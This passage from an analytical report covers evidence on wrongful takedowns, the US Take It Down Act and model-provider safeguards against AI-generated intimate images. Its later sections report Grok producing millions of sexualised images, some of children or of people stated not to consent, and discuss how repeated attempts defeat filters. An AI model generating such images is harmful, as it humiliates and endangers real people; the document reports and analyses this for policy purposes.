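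Seng's *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (2021) used software to check a much larger collection of about three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015. At least 5.5% of the notices did not describe the copyrighted work. At least 9.8% contained no removal request, misidentified the site or gave an inactive address. Software can detect missing information, but it can't tell whether a video is a parody. Seng also reports that compliance varied widely between services. Twitter removed material in response to 74.0% of copyright requests in the second half of 2015, while Microsoft's search engine Bing did so for 99.77% in the second half of 2018. Twitter may have been more careful, or it may have received worse notices.

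### Why hardly anyone objects

Counter-notices are extremely rare. Of the services and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues interviewed, only one reported receiving more than a handful a year, and many received none. A copyright owner that sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years received seven counter-notices. Two followed the owner's own administrative errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators knew the owner would not sue them there.

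IPWatchdog partly explains why the search data contain no counter-notices by noting that a search engine has no duty to tell a website's owner about a removal. That doesn't explain why counter-notices are also rare at hosts. They could be rare there because nearly all removals are correct. The Nova essay suggests that much of what users regard as fair use is infringement, and that posting the material again is easier than sending a counter-notice. The services mostly blamed their users' limited knowledge of copyright and fear of facing a media company's lawyers.

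The interviews suggest that users who don't contest a complaint may still disagree with it. At a service that closes accounts after three complaints, users typically ignored the first two but were much more willing to contest the third. The third complaint was probably no less accurate than the others, but it threatened the whole account. Most people won't risk a lawsuit over one post, even if they believe it was lawful.

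Having to reveal a name and address is another deterrent. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands complained about images their ex-wives had posted, in order to learn where the women lived. This risk is even more serious for intimate-image abuse, where the complainant and the poster have often had a relationship.

The two-week waiting period also makes a counter-notice nearly useless for urgent speech such as election campaigning. In October 2008, a month before the presidential election, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints.

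A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec is consistent with the services' account. Erickson and Kretschmer report that, under rules resembling notice-and-takedown, participants who played service providers removed too much and those who played creators seldom objected. Adding independent dispute resolution reduced the providers' mistakes. Researchers can count errors exactly in an experiment, since they know the right answer in advance, but the participants risk far less than a real company does.

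### False complaints as a test

A more direct way to study overremoval is to post something lawful, complain about it and see what the host does. Ahlert (2004), in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, describes a test with a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright. He and his colleagues put it on one American and one British host, then complained in the name of the chairman of a nonexistent "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation". According to EDRi's *Study* (2004), the text was marked on the website as freely available. The British host removed the chapter almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions.

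The difference may have arisen because American law specified what a valid notice had to contain, whereas European laws left the procedure vague. But two hosts are far too few to test this. Erickson and Kretschmer overstate Ahlert's findings when they write in their review that hosts removed the material in nearly all cases.

Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, tried the same idea with ten Dutch hosts and a public-domain text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli. Seven removed it, according to EDRi's *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text*. One of the other three had ignored all four of the complainant's emails, so it might have ignored a valid complaint too. Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent flawed notices to seven companies in India, and six removed more than the law required.

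These results support the theory of overremoval better than the Lumen data do, because the researchers knew the complaints were false. But the samples are small and old, and the researchers did not choose the hosts at random. The results show only how hosts respond to a false complaint, and the total damage also depends on how many false complaints people send.

People still send false copyright notices. In July 2026 the trade publication Search Engine Roundtable reported that such notices had led Google to remove pages from its search results. One sender had apparently given an address on an uninhabited island near Antarctica. The report quotes the search specialist Pedro Dias, who says that businesses can use false notices to remove competitors' pages because Google doesn't check who is complaining. A few striking cases can't show how common the practice is, but they do show that the weakness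 Ahlert found still exists.

Erickson and Kretschmer tracked 1,839 parodies of music videos uploaded to YouTube in 2012. After four years, 40.8% were gone, and they attribute about a third of those removals to copyright notices. Copyright law in many countries makes room for parody, so some of the copyright removals were probably wrong, though a court might have found that a particular video copied too much.

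### Germany's law on hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) applied notice-and-takedown to insults, threats, incitement and other criminal speech. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful content within seven days. Authorities could fine a company up to €50 million if its system for handling complaints was seriously deficient, but not for a single wrong decision.

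The companies' own reports for the first half of 2018 show that networks left up much of the content people flagged. Critics had predicted that they would delete nearly all of it.

| Network | Items reported under NetzDG | Removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 10.8% |

The networks didn't accept complaints automatically. But a low removal rate doesn't rule out overremoval, because many of the complaints may have been baseless. If only 10% of the items reported to YouTube had been unlawful, most of its removals would have been wrong. Facebook's total was small mainly because it kept its NetzDG form separate from its ordinary reporting tool. In 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for publishing incomplete figures.

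The networks also checked reported posts against their own rules first, and most of what they deleted broke those rules. The German government's 2020 evaluation found no clear evidence of overremoval. Marc Liesching and other German researchers argued in 2021 that official reports could not settle whether overremoval had occurred, because NetzDG may have led companies to tighten their own rules and delete more posts under them, and those deletions would not appear as NetzDG removals.

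For a 2024 study, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, collected comments that had disappeared from popular pages in Germany, France and Sweden and asked lawyers to assess them. The lawyers judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments to be lawful, depending on the country and platform. These figures do not show who deleted the comments or why, and a newspaper, for example, may delete lawful comments from its own page because they are rude.

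There is also some evidence of benefits. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that after NetzDG took effect, anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in places with more far-right Facebook users. Overall, the law does not seem to have caused the mass deletion its critics feared, but it remains uncertain whether it caused moderate overremoval.

### Services that closed after FOSTA

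The strongest evidence that liability can suppress lawful speech comes from FOSTA, an American law on sex trafficking that took effect in April 2018. It removed Section 230's protection against some claims related to sex trafficking and made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution.

The classified ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section in March 2018, after Congress had passed the bill but before the president signed it. The company said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used the section were only looking for a date or a friend. Reddit banned several communities about paid sex at about the same time.

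Prosecutors hardly used the new offence created by FOSTA. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under it in almost three years. No court had awarded a victim damages under the law's new civil provision. Federal agents had seized Backpage, the best-known site for prostitution advertisements, a few days before FOSTA became law, and prosecutors relied on older offences.

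The law may have reduced trafficking despite this contrast, since a threat that works leaves fewer people to prosecute. But the same office found that the market had moved to sites abroad and to social media, which made it harder for the police to collect evidence. Craigslist's decision also makes economic sense, because its personals advertisements were free and even a small risk of prosecution could outweigh what it gained by keeping them. Takedown statistics wouldn't include the millions of advertisements that people could no longer post, because nobody complained about them.

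### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union now publishes far more data on removals than the United States, because the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decisions. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Act began to apply, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them.

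Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions. If internal appeals were spread evenly over the two years, users filed more than 20,000 of them for each outside review. Users who persist that far are probably atypical, and their cases may also be atypical.

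These figures are weak evidence about the effects of legal liability. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. Keller and Leerssen, in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, likewise distinguish takedowns that the law requires from those that platforms make voluntarily. If Instagram restores a photograph because it didn't break the nudity rules, for example, nobody has decided whether the photograph was legal. The distinction can be blurry, however, since a platform may write strict rules partly to avoid legal trouble.

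The outside bodies' figures also mix two kinds of mistake. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about content that a platform left up as well as content that it removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A reversal may therefore mean that the platform removed too much or too little. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that limited cooperation and information-sharing by platforms still hamper these bodies. A reviewer who can't see a deleted post can hardly judge whether it broke a rule. Eder and Russo work for one of the bodies. Hughes, who runs another, says in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the system has enormous potential. All three know the system well, but they also benefit if more people use it.

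### Four different quantities

Arguments about takedown often conflate four quantities. Invalid notices are a share of the complaints hosts receive. Wrongful removals are a share of what hosts take down. Deterred speech is posts that people never make, or can no longer make because a service has closed. Underremoval is the unlawful content that stays up.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
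|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample of notices | Defective complaints | Whether the host complied, and often whether the material was lawful |
| Sending false complaints | How readily hosts remove lawful material | How often real people send such complaints |
| Counting appeals and reversals | Disputed decisions that a reviewer changed | Mistakes that nobody disputed |
| Tracking services before and after a law | Closures and new restrictions | How much lawful and unlawful content each closure removed |
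| Reporting unlawful content and checking what stays up | Underremoval | Wrongful removals |

The copyright studies contain little evidence about underremoval. Seng counted 3.8 million removal requests in the archive for 2011 and 565 million for 2015. The increase could mean that copyright owners were finding more of the pirated material or, as they complain, that the same files kept reappearing. Urban and colleagues also heard of foreign sites that ignore American notices. Audits of how platforms respond to reports of intimate images test underremoval much more directly.

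Reversal rates are the easiest figures to misread. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and a reviewer who is always right reverses 6,000. The reversal rate is 30%, the same as the Commission's figure. The error rate among all removals could still be almost anything, because users did not appeal the other 980,000.

| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
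| Wrongful removals | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 6,000 (30% of them) | 6,000 (3% of them) |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 14,000 (1.4% of them) | 14,000 (1.8% of them) |
| Appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

People who lose a lawful post often object in the first case but rarely do in the second, much like the users who ignored their first two copyright complaints. The second platform makes ten times as many mistakes as the first but has the same reversal rate. A platform could even lower its reversal rate by making appeals so easy that people with hopeless cases also appealed.

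To estimate the real error rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of everything platforms removed, including removals that nobody appealed, and have independent reviewers check the original material. For intimate images, the reviewers would also have to ask the people shown whether they had consented.

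## How do the new removal duties for intimate images work?

Until May 19, 2026, no federal law required an American social network to remove the student's picture of his classmate unless someone could claim copyright in it. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls copyright one of the most powerful ways to get intimate images removed, but points out that it is meant to protect copyright holders, and the classmate may not be one.

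Section 3 of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* lets a person depicted in an intimate image seek its removal on the ground that she did not consent to its publication. Congress passed the bill on April 28, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Platforms had a year from its signing to set up a removal process.

### From request to removal

The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for their users' content, such as a social network. It also covers sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent as part of their business, such as a site devoted to sexual deepfakes. It exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mainly publish material they have selected themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments section. The last exemption doesn't apply to sites in the business of publishing intimate images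 without consent.

The duty applies to an intimate image published on the platform without the consent of the person shown, no matter who posted it, so it should also cover an image that Grok posts in a reply on X.

Her request must be in writing and contain:

- her signature, which can be electronic, or that of someone she has authorised;
- enough information for the network to find the picture;
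- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any relevant information;
- her contact details.

A person requesting removal needs no lawyer or police report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, also wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and let everyone involved track each request, according to the National Law Review's *FTC's TAKE IT DOWN Act Stakeholder Letter Signals Heightened Compliance Priority* (2026).

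If she sends the request at once, the network must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. If ten other students have uploaded the same file, software can find their copies by comparing digital fingerprints. A student who cropped the picture or added a caption has arguably made a different image. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear and suggests considering tools that recognise altered copies. The Act does not expressly require platforms to block new uploads, so if the picture returns next month, she may have to send another request. She must also send a separate request to every other platform that shows it.

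If the network ignores her, section 3 gives her no right to sue. She can complain to the FTC, which can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not specify whether a violation is a request, a picture or a day of delay. If each ignored request counts as a violation, a platform that ignored 25 could owe about $1.3 million, none of which would compensate the victims.

### The differences from copyright takedown

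| | Copyright (section 512) | Intimate images (Take It Down Act, section 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The copyright owner or its agent | The person shown, or someone she authorises |
| Sworn statement | The sender swears, under penalty of perjury, that it may act for the owner | None; a signature and a statement of good-faith belief are enough |
| Deadline | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
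| Other copies | Those that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Notice to the poster | The host must tell him to keep its protection against a suit by him | No duty to tell him |
| Counter-notice | Yes; the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | None |
| Penalty for false claims | Damages and legal fees for knowing falsehoods | None in the Act |
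| Protection for removing lawful material | Yes, if the host follows the counter-notice procedure | Yes, if it acted in good faith on facts that made unlawful publication apparent |
| Enforcer | The copyright owner, in court | The FTC |
| Cost of ignoring a valid complaint | Loss of the safe harbour, and possible damages of up to $150,000 per work | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

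Under the Take It Down Act, failing to act on a valid removal request is itself a violation, whereas a host that refuses a copyright notice can still win in court if the material was lawful. The Act doesn't define "valid". If a request is valid whenever it contains the four required items, a platform could break the law by refusing a false one. If it is valid only when the person shown did not consent, the platform has 48 hours to judge whether they consented, which it can't observe.

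Removing the post is the safer choice for the network. Suppose the network earns five cents from a post and the FTC penalises only one in every thousand unlawful refusals to remove one. The expected penalty for an unlawful refusal is about $53, so the network is better off removing the post whenever the chance that keeping it is unlawful exceeds roughly 1 in 1,000. This incentive is far weaker than full liability for every mistake, but it still favours removal in nearly every doubtful case.

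The removal duty is also wider than the crime, since section 3 contains no conditions about public concern or harm.

### An audit from before the Act

The best test of how a platform handles these complaints is now out of date. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to make nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and ran searches to confirm that the faces matched nobody real. Ten new accounts on X each posted all five pictures. The researchers waited at least ten days to see whether X would act on its own. They then posed as the women and reported half the posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me", and the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo".

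| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In an interview with Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Li concluded that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." That is the most natural reading of the result, but others are possible. X's nudity form required official identification, and the complainants did not exist, so X may have doubted them. The copyright form instead required a street address and a legal declaration, and X rejected a short copyright message in a preliminary test. The pictures in both groups averaged only about eight views each, so low viewership can't explain the difference.

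X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. The audit also covered only one platform, and all five invented women were white and looked young.

The result is also evidence of overremoval, because all 25 copyright complaints were false. The researchers had invented the photographers and generated their addresses at random, yet X removed everything and suspended the accounts. When a law backs a complaint form, a platform may comply with false complaints as well as true ones.

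Preliminary tests also showed that reporting one copy of a picture left other copies up, even on the same account. The duty to look for identical copies is meant to fix this. X also emailed copyright complaints in full, including the complainant's name and address, to the account that had posted the picture. Under the Take It Down Act, the classmate has to give her contact details only to the platform.

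No published test appears to have repeated the audit since the new duties began. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a November study of X, still relies on the 2024 results when it discusses removals. A new audit could use the same design with the Take It Down form, and would be more informative if it also included requests to remove lawful pictures, which X should refuse.

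### What has happened since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Apple and Discord, to remind them of their obligations (FTC, 2026). On the day enforcement began, the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no process for making them.

A day later, the FTC (2026) warned twelve companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. The agency did not name the companies, and Orrick notes that the letters did not make a formal finding. The letters may also rest on a broad reading of the Act, because a tool that sends a nude picture privately to the customer who ordered it has published nothing that the classmate could ask to have removed. The duty applies more clearly to a site that displays its customers'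 pictures in a public gallery.

As of early December 2026, no formal case against a platform under section 3 appears to have become public, and the FTC does not seem to have released the number of complaints. In September, the agency was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it scheduled a December session for librarians on the law. Six months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence either that platforms are complying or that the agency is neglecting its job.

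*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't require companies to cover intimate images in their transparency reports. There also appear to be no public data on wrongful removals under the Act. Nobody outside the companies can say how many requests were false, how many lawful pictures were removed, or how many of those were later restored.

In the most visible court fight, xAI sued in July to block Minnesota's state ban on nudification technology, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the ban is far too broad. The suit does not challenge the federal removal duty, and banning a tool raises different questions from requiring the removal of a reported image.

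It is also unclear whether the Act has reduced the number of deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time the bill passed and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site of its kind, closed. They compared the forums' sexual deepfake sections with sections on other pornography to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them both rose. But some of those users may have come from the closed site, so total activity could have fallen even as these forums grew. The study also can't separate the bill's effect from that of the closure, and it measured the response to the bill's passage, a year before platforms had to remove anything.

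### Why victims want a short deadline

The strongest argument for the deadline is how quickly pictures spread. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. If the classmate finds the picture on the day the student posts it, a removal 47 hours later is lawful but comes too late to prevent most of the harm among her fellow students. It still helps keep the picture from people who search for her name the next year.

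Voluntary reporting also had a poor record. Harlan and colleagues describe a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge in which 95% of the victims interviewed were dissatisfied with how platforms responded. More than half of those who reported intimate-image abuse received no reply. People who go to a charity are not a random sample of victims, because those who got a quick removal may never have needed its help, but a failure rate anywhere near this would be hard to excuse.

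Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large platforms as a victim would. None gave a clear date for a decision or a way to ask questions afterwards. TikTok and X said they would hide a reported picture from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. Only Reddit used the Act's name as a main reporting category, although X offered it as an option within another form. The researchers finished around the time the duties took effect and did not test whether platforms removed anything.

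They argue that platforms should remove a picture as soon as the person in it says she did not consent, and check afterwards. Their reasoning is that an abusive picture left online does far more damage than a lawful one that disappears for a few days. For most nude pictures posted by third parties, this seems right. But their proposal also includes a strong appeal process, and the Act requires only the fast removal. (Crockett has advised two organisations that help victims, StopNCII.org and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, and writes here in a personal capacity.)

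Even when a platform meets every deadline, the victim still has to search for pictures of herself, and her searches can make them more prominent in the results. A service such as StopNCII.org reduces this burden by sharing digital fingerprints of a victim's pictures with participating platforms, which can then block uploads. Participation is voluntary, however, and Li and colleagues note that editing a picture can defeat the fingerprint. An offender can also use an AI tool to make a new picture whose fingerprint has not been shared.

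The Act probably doesn't cover some abusive pictures. It takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of the classmate in a bikini would not normally qualify. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations from early 2026 in which Grok had generated an image, and estimated that around 3% produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. About 54% of those cases involved putting the person in a sexualised outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity (some involved both). Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

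### What the critics fear

Although the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative runs a helpline for victims, it has criticized the Act. Harlan and colleagues report that it warned the removal process has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". It also objected that the protection for good-faith removal could leave people with no remedy if their lawful posts are taken down.

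A rival or former partner could, for example, sign a request in an adult performer's name asking a platform to remove pictures that she published herself. The platform has two days to act and may never have verified her identity. The Act gives her no notice or appeal. She could sue only the person who lied, if she can identify them.

The risk to political speech is narrower than the general warnings suggest. If a politician falsely claims that an embarrassing video is an intimate image, a moderator can see at a glance that everyone in it is dressed, even though consent can't be judged by looking. The danger is greater for pictures that contain nudity, such as a photograph of a topless protest, evidence of sexual misconduct by an official, or an obscene caricature. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the removal system could reach more content than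 the criminal provision does. It would also reach more than Congress intended if a platform saved money by letting software approve every request without human review. Victims interviewed by Li and others also wanted more human involvement in these decisions.

The initiative's third objection is that the Act exempts sites that choose their own content. This does leave a gap for a pornography company that selects its videos and unknowingly publishes one without consent, but the exemption does not apply to a site that regularly publishes nonconsensual material.

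Private messaging is a harder case. Congress exempted email but not messaging apps, and the FTC (2026) lists messaging among the services the Act covers. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the provider can't look for a picture or its copies. The words "known" and "reasonable" in the Act may excuse the provider, but a cautious company could abandon encryption instead. Instagram recently removed it from its messages, though there is no evidence that the Act was the reason. Harlan and colleagues observe that removing encryption makes more abuse reportable but reduces users' privacy, and that victims fleeing a violent partner may depend on encrypted messages.

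Critics also worry that the FTC could choose its cases to punish unfriendly companies and spare friendly ones, since no one else can enforce section 3. President Trump gave them some reason for concern in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself too. There is no public record yet to test this fear against. Naming the companies that receive warnings and publishing complaint totals for each platform would make selective enforcement easier to detect.

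### Britain, India and the NO FAKES bill

In February 2026 the British government announced the same 48-hour deadline for intimate images, to be added through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. In June, Harlan and colleagues still described the amendment as forthcoming. Ofcom, which can already penalise a platform for poor systems, has wider powers than the FTC has under section 3. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, a more serious threat to a large platform than $53,088.

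India went much further with amended rules that took effect in February 2026. Platforms now have two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about an intimate or impersonating image, including an artificially altered one, and three hours to obey a removal order from a court or the government. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its safe harbour. A two-hour deadline would spare the classmate much of the harm, but it leaves almost no time to examine a disputed picture, and small companies may have nobody on duty at night.

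In the United States, the NO FAKES bill would extend removal requests beyond nudity to unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. It could cover a cloned voice or a fake celebrity endorsement, which the Take It Down Act does not. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* describes what appears to be this bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it after a few senators raised First Amendment concerns that they thought they could resolve before a full Senate vote. Those concerns are more serious for this bill than for rules on nude images, because replicas of politicians and celebrities are a normal part of satire. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary and parody, but platforms would have to decide whether they apply, which requires more than checking for nudity.

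## What can a model provider prevent that a host platform cannot?

When a student uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the host platform's duty to remove it takes effect only after he has posted it and she has found it. A model provider can act before the picture exists. If the app runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives the clothed photograph and the instruction to undress her, and it has the result before the student does. It can intervene at several points, some long before he opens the app.

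### From training data to watermarks

An image model learns what things look like from its training pictures, so if the developer removes sexual images before training, the model will be bad at drawing naked people. Pictures of children need particular care, because a model that has learned about both children and sex can combine the two even if no training picture did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) mentions an accusation that Grok's training data included child sexual abuse material. Filtering makes a model less useful to medical illustrators and figure artists. It is also imprecise, because the developer has to choose what to leave out long before anyone picks a victim.

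Refusal training uses examples to teach a model to decline certain requests. A provider can also change a model's behaviour with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each request. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes a lawsuit by Virginia, which alleges that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. Stricter instructions take little effort to add, but they make the model refuse some honest users, such as a swimwear shop editing its catalogue.

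Neither method can establish consent. The provider could ask the student whether his classmate agreed, but he would say yes. The practical choice is to refuse all requests to undress a real person, including those from the few adults who want such pictures of themselves. Those adults lose much less than a satirist would under a ban on all pictures of real people.

A model provider can use separate software to check requests before the model acts on them and pictures before the user receives them. This gives the provider better evidence than a social network has. If a user submits a photograph of a clothed person and the model returns a nude version, the nude is certainly fake, but a social network receives only the nude.

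Suppose each check misses 10% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of abusive requests would get past both, but almost 2% of lawful ones would be blocked. In practice, both checks are likely to miss the same difficult cases, so more than 1% of abusive requests would get through.

A determined user can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give him a 64% chance of getting at least one picture. Suspending his account after three refusals cuts that to 14%. But a photographer who has 2% of her lawful requests refused would reach her third refusal after about 150 edits, so a provider should consider how serious and how frequent the refusals are before suspending anyone. A provider that supplies an app may know only the app's account, not the student's, and suspending the app's account would cut off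 all its customers.

A provider can also mark the images and videos it generates as AI-made, with a hidden watermark or a signed record attached to the file. A mark can help a platform label a fake political video or trace an image to the service that made it, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making a fake. A mark that identifies the user's account would help the police, but it could also expose an anonymous satirist. The provider can't control whether the mark survives later copying, and a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real. Marks are most useful against fraud and electoral deception, where the harm comes from people believing the fake. They help less when a fake picture humiliates a student, because she would be humiliated even if everyone knew it was fake.

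### What happened with Grok

Grok is the best test so far of what a provider's choices can do, because its developer, xAI, publicly loosened and then tightened its controls. In summer 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" that could produce adult content (Desmarais, 2026). According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December. Fortune (2026) reports that the problem grew late that month, when Grok began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and the edited image would appear publicly.

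Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, also took samples, as did AI Forensics, which published its figures in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

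| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7, sorted by AI models with some manual checks | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
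| AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The three estimates are fairly close, given their different definitions, but none of them counts unlawful images. The Center did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so a picture an adult requested of herself in a swimsuit would have counted. Fontana and colleagues, who did check for lack of consent, found sexualised pictures of real people in only about 3% of the conversations they examined, perhaps partly because their sample covered a quieter period. Even 3% of 4.4 million would be 132,000 pictures in nine days.

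The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the 101 images were still on X on January 15. Some images could still be opened at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts. X could hardly have kept up by removing images one at a time while Grok was adding nearly half a million a day.

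### The restrictions and what they achieved

On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription. A paywall discourages casual users and leaves a payment record police can use. But Ashley St Clair, whose photographs users had turned into explicit images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. She said the change put the burden on victims to report abuse and on the police to track people down.

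On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's public images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. Most of that fall came before X announced its second set of limits, so the paywall or earlier, unannounced changes probably caused much of it. The paywall also greatly reduced the total number of images. The update also found that Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit material than Grok did on X.

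Nine reporters tested Grok's new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

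In many of these prompts, the reporters told Grok that the person had not consented or would feel humiliated, which a provider normally doesn't know. Grok often made the picture anyway, so the difficulty of knowing about consent doesn't explain its failures in those cases. Its rivals' refusals suggest that better safeguards were feasible. However, the reporters framed their prompts as abuse, so a chatbot that refused to edit any photograph would have got a perfect score, and the test can't show how often the rival systems also refuse lawful requests.

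Later evidence is more favourable to xAI. In June, researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some users were complaining online about the stricter moderation. But Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

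### The investigations

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers an AI-generated picture if users can share it with each other on the service, or if it appears in search results. The Act also requires age checks for pornographic output. It does not generally cover other pictures that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom could therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created illegal ones. The British privacy regulator opened its own investigation of both companies, which covers whether Grok had appropriate safeguards.

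According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also announced that it would audit X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed an unrelated weakness in its age checks for pornography. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no findings yet against X over Grok, but Ofcom promises a further update before the end of the year.

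On January 26, the European Commission began investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of them. She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A new EU ban on nudification tools took effect the same week her article appeared, but she asks whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

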